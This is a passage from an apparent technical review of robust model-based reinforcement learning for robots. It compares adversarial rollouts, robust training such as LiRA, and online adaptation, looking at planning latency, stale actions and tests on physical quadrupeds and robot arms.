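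But the learning is slow. In the tasks with 50-step episodes, the published schedule gives about one gradient step every two episodes, so the model barely changes during the first few episodes. Most of the gain also depended on keeping what the predictor had learned in earlier episodes. In a separate comparison, an agent that reset its predictor at the start of each episode reached a best score of 0.289, while one that kept it reached 0.729 with the same number of updates.

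This would matter a great deal for a Hopper with a heavier torso. In the tasks of Zhang and colleagues, an agent that performs poorly can still collect data until the end of the episode. When a Hopper falls, the episode ends after a few steps, so it gathers few examples, mostly of falling. On a physical robot, each fall might also cause damage. The corrections to the Hopper in *Fast Plasticity Recalibrates a Frozen World Model* had a much smaller effect.

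Zhang and colleagues changed the dynamics only once, so they did not test what happens when the old dynamics return. They warn that the updates may make the predictor less accurate on the old dynamics. A robot that had adapted to carrying a load might then have to adapt again after putting it down.

*Reflexive World Models* (NeurIPS 2025) uses the trajectory that the world model predicts as a reference and adjusts the robot's actions to bring the robot back towards it. If a heavier leg lags behind its predicted position, for instance, the correction would be more torque. Such a correction can take effect much sooner than a world model that needs hundreds of episodes to adapt. It makes sense only if the robot can still follow the original trajectory, which a weak motor or a slippery floor may prevent.

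### What each approach asks for

The methods differ most in what an engineer has to know or provide before the physics change. "Adversarial rollouts" again refers to the planner of Herremans and colleagues.

| Approach | Needed in advance | Networks that learn for the sake of robustness | Start of protection | If the physics stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues' forces | A simulator that can push on the body | Policy and adversary | First step | Little or no loss |
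| Tessler and colleagues' actions | Strength of the adversary | Policy, adversary and value estimate | First step | Often a gain, but a loss on the pendulum |
| RMBPO | The constant $\eta$ | Auxiliary model, policy and value estimate | First step | Sometimes a loss |
| Queeney and colleagues' altered transitions | Size of the alterations | Two perturbation networks, policy and value estimates | First step | Usually a loss of reward |
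| Domain randomization | Adjustable simulator, and the right parameters and ranges | Policy and value estimate | First step | Varies by task |
| AD-RRL | The fraction $\alpha$ | Diffusion model, return estimate and policy | First step | Little or no loss |
| RAPO | Adjustable simulator, parameters, ranges and two budgets | Policy, value estimate and the network that predicts $\eta$ | First step | Almost no loss |
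| JEPA-TTT | Nothing about the change | Predictor | After many episodes | Not tested |
| Adversarial rollouts | Radius and disagreement threshold | None | First step | A loss if the radius is too large |

Robust training looks best when the likely changes are known and a good simulator exists. Its computation is done before deployment, so the robot then only has to run a policy network. However, the policy stays cautious even when conditions have not changed. Post-hoc planning is most useful when the agent is already trained or its operator wants to adjust its caution from day to day.

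None of these studies compares adversarial planning at inference with robust training or online adaptation, so it is unknown which approach protects a robot best. RMBPO would be the easiest to compare with the post-hoc planner, because both build on MBPO and used 125,000 training steps on the Hopper. Their published curves are not enough for this comparison, because they come from separate experiments with few agents.

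The approaches could also be combined. An adversary could protect the robot during its first episodes with a new load, while the world model learns from the observed transitions. As the predictions improve, the ball no longer has to cover the error caused by the load, so the planner could reduce its radius. However, the nominal value function would still reflect the old physics. JEPA-TTT avoids that problem only because it plans with predicted rewards and no learned value at the end of the plan.

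## Computing time and evidence from physical machines

A planner that uses adversarial rollouts does all its computing between one action and the next, so it can protect a physical robot only if it finishes before the next action is due.

### Where the time goes

For every action, the planner scores $K$ candidate sequences of $N$ steps in each of $J$ planning iterations, and the adversary takes $M$ PGD steps at each predicted state. Every PGD step needs a gradient of the value network, so the number of gradients per action is

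$$K\times N\times J\times M .$$

At a depth of 40, choosing one Hopper action requires an estimated 143,360 predicted transitions, and therefore 143,360 gradients if $M$ is 1 or 430,080 if $M$ is 3.

Only the candidates can run in parallel, so using fewer of them saves little time. When Goh and colleagues cut the candidates from 512 to 64 in plain TD-MPC2, the time per DMControl step fell only from 27.3 to 26.9 milliseconds, while the average return fell from 820 to 639. To save more time, a planner has to reduce its depth, planning iterations or PGD steps.

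By a rough estimate, the adversary makes planning three to seven times slower. This estimate counts only the network passes that must run in order, and assumes that a pass through any of the networks takes about the same time and that the seven ensemble members run in parallel. A planner without the adversary then needs one pass per predicted step, and each PGD step adds two more, one forward through the value network and one backward. Herremans and colleagues timed only the full planner, so the actual slowdown is unknown.

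### Measured times and control intervals

The Hopper in Gymnasium receives a new action every four simulation steps of 0.002 seconds, or every 8 milliseconds. For the Reacher, the interval is two steps of 0.01 seconds, or 20 milliseconds, according to the Farama Foundation's *Reacher* documentation. The table compares these intervals with the planning times that Herremans and colleagues report. Those times include copying data to and from the graphics card.

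| Graphics card | Hopper, depth 20 | Relative to 8 ms | Reacher, depth 5 | Relative to 20 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 90 ms | 11 times | 15 ms | 0.75 times |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 120 ms | 15 times | 24 ms | 1.2 times |
| A6000 | 150 ms | 19 times | 19 ms | 0.95 times |
| H200 | 90 ms | 11 times | 14 ms | 0.7 times |

On Hopper, the method is at least eleven times too slow for real time. On Reacher it is borderline, since three of the cards finish within the interval but the A6000 leaves only 1 millisecond for reading sensors and sending commands. The paper gives a single time per card with no measure of spread, so it doesn't show whether the slowest steps would also meet a robot's deadline.

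The Hopper times are for a depth of 20, but the paper's settings list a depth of 40. Doubling the depth doubles the number of sequential steps, so computing an action would probably take 180 to 300 milliseconds, or 22 to 38 control intervals. Longer rollouts made the Hopper more robust, so the published speed and robustness results appear to come from different settings.

A more powerful GPU may not speed up planning much. The H200, a data-centre processor, was no faster on Hopper than the RTX 4090, a consumer card, which again suggests that the planner's speed is limited by running small steps one after another. At depth 20, both cards take about 0.64 milliseconds per predicted step, including the adversary. The 8-millisecond interval therefore fits about 12 predicted steps in a row, such as three planning iterations at a depth of four.

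The timed code also used 16-bit numbers, which are faster to compute with but less precise. In bfloat16, the format used on three of the four cards, numbers between 256 and 512 round to a multiple of 2. A good Hopper plan scores about 300, so if the code stored its scores in this format, rounding would usually erase a single shift that lowers the value by 0.3. Twenty such shifts add up to 6 points before discounting, which is enough to remain visible after rounding. Herremans and colleagues do not state whether their robustness tests used the same precision.

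### What a late action does

A simulator pauses while the planner computes an action, but a physical robot keeps moving. By the time the action is ready, the robot may no longer be in the state the action was meant for. Goh and colleagues call this error a stale action.

Suppose the Hopper is tipping at 1 radian per second when the planner reads its state. After 90 milliseconds it has tipped another 0.09 radians, nearly half the 0.2-radian tilt that ends the episode. After 180 milliseconds, the likely time at depth 40, it has tipped 0.18 radians. The planner's torque then suits the robot's earlier, more upright position. The delay has also changed the state by more than the 0.06 by which the adversary may shift a prediction, so the uncertainty set does not cover the change.

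Something has to control the robot while the planner computes. The trained policy could do it, because it computes an action within a few milliseconds, but then the planner would choose only about one action in twelve and could add little robustness. The robot could instead carry out the next actions of its previous plan. A 20-step plan lasts 160 milliseconds, which covers the wait, but the robot would replan far less often. The planner could also predict where the robot will be when the plan is ready and plan from there, but that prediction comes from the world model, which mispredicts how a robot with a heavier torso moves.

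Fast-TD-MPC lowers the average planning time by planning only in unfamiliar states, but each planned action takes as long as before. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) calls the repeated rollouts of MPC a major bottleneck for running large world models in real time.

All of this can be tested without a robot. An experimenter could let the simulated Hopper keep moving while the planner computes, and the Real-World RL Suite already includes delays. Herremans and colleagues report no such test, so their results show how the planner performs when it has unlimited time to compute.

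### A world model trained against a mild adversary

One way to avoid the delay is to move the adversary out of the planner. *LiRA* (Kobayashi, 2024) uses a network to disturb the robot while it collects training data, and the world model learns from the disturbed movements. The robot then plans in that model with an ordinary sampling planner, which takes no longer than planning in any other world model of the same size.

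LiRA's adversary also has a different aim. It does not look for states of low value but for disturbances that make the next state hard to predict. If $d$ is the disturbance, $\varpi(d\mid s)$ the adversary's distribution over disturbances and $\varpi(d)$ a distribution of mild random noise, training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\varpi}\;\mathbb E\big[-\lambda\ln p_\theta(s',r\mid s,a)-(1-\lambda)\ln p_\theta(s',r\mid s,a,d)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\varpi(d\mid s)\,\Vert\,\varpi(d)\big).$$

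The first term trains the model the planner uses, which isn't given the disturbance, and the second trains a model that is. The last term pushes the adversary towards mild noise.

The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, adjusts automatically to keep the adversary moderate. Kobayashi sets a tolerance $\rho$ for how much better the informed model may predict than the uninformed one. The experiments use $\rho=1.5$, which allows the informed model to give the observed outcome up to $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, times the probability that the uninformed model gives it. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, $\lambda$ rises towards 1 and the adversary falls back to mild noise. If the gap is smaller, $\lambda$ falls and the disturbances get stronger. An engineer still has to choose $\rho$ by hand.

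Kobayashi first tested this on a simulated worm, in which the robot controlled four joints and the adversary controlled two to four tail joints. Worms trained with mild noise moved fast but slowed down under strong disturbances. Worms trained with an unrestricted adversary were steady but slow throughout, and worms trained with LiRA fell between the two. On a combined score where higher is better, LiRA came first with all three tail lengths, though its lead was small with four tail joints (−360 against −394, with spreads of 117 and 197). The averages leave out the best and worst of 12 trained models and any outliers, so they may exclude some failures.

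### Two objections to robust planning

Kobayashi prefers this to a planner that considers the worst case because such a planner needs extra computation at inference and, if it performs well, it is hard to tell whether the robustness comes from the model or the planner.

How much the first objection matters depends on the planner. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that works from camera images in a latent world model. It computes a tube around each plan, a region that should contain the real trajectory given the prediction errors on held-out data, and requires the whole tube to stay within the safety limits. In simulation on an RTX 4090, one step took 0.36 seconds on two tasks and 0.65 seconds on a third, in which two arms move a rope. Leaving out the tube saved at most about a tenth of that time. In a task where an arm had to move a cube without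 lifting its gripper above 9 centimetres, the planner with tubes succeeded safely in 94% of runs, and the versions without them in 22% to 28%. The tubes therefore added little computing time in these tests, but the planner was already slow without them. Adversarial rollouts may add a larger share, because each PGD step has to wait for the previous one.

Herremans and colleagues' comparison with plain MPC answers much of the second objection. Both planners use the same frozen world models, so a better model cannot explain the difference in their performance. This is clearest for the Hopper, where most of the gain came from the adversary. The comparison covers only changes to one parameter at a time.

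The comparison doesn't measure how much a more robust world model would have achieved without the adversary. Measuring that would require four agents, pairing both an ordinary and a LiRA-trained model with both a plain and an adversarial planner. If plain planning in the LiRA-trained model did as well as adversarial planning in the ordinary one, the robot could be as robust without the delay, but it would need a different training process.

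### LiRA on a four-legged robot

Kobayashi also trained LiRA on a physical quadruped, without a simulator. The planner ran on a laptop and set the robot's stride length and how stiffly its legs resisted a push, updating both 20 times a second. An onboard controller turned these settings into joint movements at 100 cycles a second. During training, the adversary fed virtual sideways forces of up to 150 newtons, nearly the robot's weight, into the leg controller, which moved the legs as if something had pushed them.

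Even this planner had trouble finishing within 50 milliseconds. It could not process the robot's 84 sensor readings in that time, so another network compressed them to 28 numbers. The planner looked 12 steps ahead with 256 candidates and ran up to four iterations, so it predicted at most 48 steps one after another, compared with 280 for the Hopper at depth 40. The laptop sometimes stopped before the fourth iteration to stay within the time limit, and sometimes still exceeded it.

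The design suggests how a robot could run adversarial rollouts in the time between decisions. At 0.64 milliseconds per predicted step, a 50-millisecond interval has room for seven planning iterations of 11 steps each. Those 11 steps would cover 0.55 seconds, compared with 0.32 seconds for the Hopper's 40 steps of 8 milliseconds. But the adversary would get only 11 shifts instead of 40, the world model would have to learn to predict over the longer interval, and the robot would need a fast low-level controller to keep its balance between decisions.

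The robot practised for 160 episodes of up to 30 seconds, which produced about 80 minutes of data. Collecting the data took just under two hours, including the planner's overruns and communication delays. The whole experiment lasted more than six hours, including training between episodes and pauses to cool the motors.

After 40 minutes of data, with mostly mild disturbances, the robot tried to stay in place under strong periodic forces and lost its balance. After 80 minutes, it made its legs less stiff and stepped in the direction of the push. Its return under those forces rose only from 682 to 703, but its behaviour clearly changed. The robot also kept its balance when a person pulled it in four directions.

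This is good evidence that the method works on a real machine, but weak evidence that it works because of the adversary. The second model had twice as much data as the first, and Kobayashi did not train the robot for 80 minutes with only mild noise as a comparison. The tests also used pushes, not a lasting change such as a heavier body.

The trial also shows that a physical adversary can damage the robot, which an adversary that exists only in a planner's rollouts cannot do directly. While Kobayashi was debugging the system, an excessive disturbance tipped the robot over and damaged its frame. When training continued to 120 minutes, the disturbances grew more aggressive and the robot lost its balance more often, because $\lambda$ adjusted too slowly to restrain them.

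### Robust planners on physical machines

No published work appears to have tested adversarial rollouts in a learned world model on a physical robot. Herremans and colleagues tested their method only in simulation. Seo and colleagues detected real failures of a robot arm by searching for bad outcomes in a video model, but recognizing a bad plan is easier than controlling a robot at every step.

The closest trial from 2025 or 2026 is in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*. A physical Kuka arm pushed a T-shaped block while the planner computed a region guaranteed to contain every state the learned model could reach from a slightly uncertain starting position. The planner produced about ten plans a second, or five when it also used gradients to shrink the region. A faster neural controller used the first few actions of each plan as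 targets, so the arm did not have to wait for the next plan. The guarantee assumes the learned dynamics are correct, so it does not cover a heavier block. The paper calls the hardware test qualitative and gives no success rate.

Nath and colleagues ran the ordinary planner without tubes, rather than their robust planner, on two physical arms. The arms stretched a rope to match a goal image in one trial and moved it forwards in another. Gandhi and colleagues' Robust MPPI drove a real car in real time, but it has no adversary.

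Robust training has gone further in tests on physical machines. *MAGICS* (2024) trained a safety policy against an adversary in a simulator, then used the policy without the adversary to keep a physical Unitree Go-2, a four-legged robot, from falling while a person tugged at it from different angles.

Ordinary planning in learned world models is now fairly common on physical robots. In *MoRE* (2026), a robot pushes a box and bends a soft toy sloth into a given pose, and in *AdaReP* (2026), a Franka arm opens a door and moves a T-shaped block with learned one-step models. Slow tasks like these suit a slow planner because a box stays where it is while the planner computes. A hopping robot keeps moving during that time, so it needs a faster planner.

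In *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), two agents with learned world models trained in simulation to align a wrench with a nut, then did so on a physical robot without further training. At the size used in training, the new method succeeded in 74% of 31 trials and the older one, TD-M(PC)², in 61%. At the smallest size, which neither had trained on, the rates fell to 33% and 20% of 15 trials. The new method was ahead at every size, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. Reliably detecting a difference between 74% and 61% would take about 200 trials per agent. A test of adversarial rollouts on a robot that can fall might need as many.
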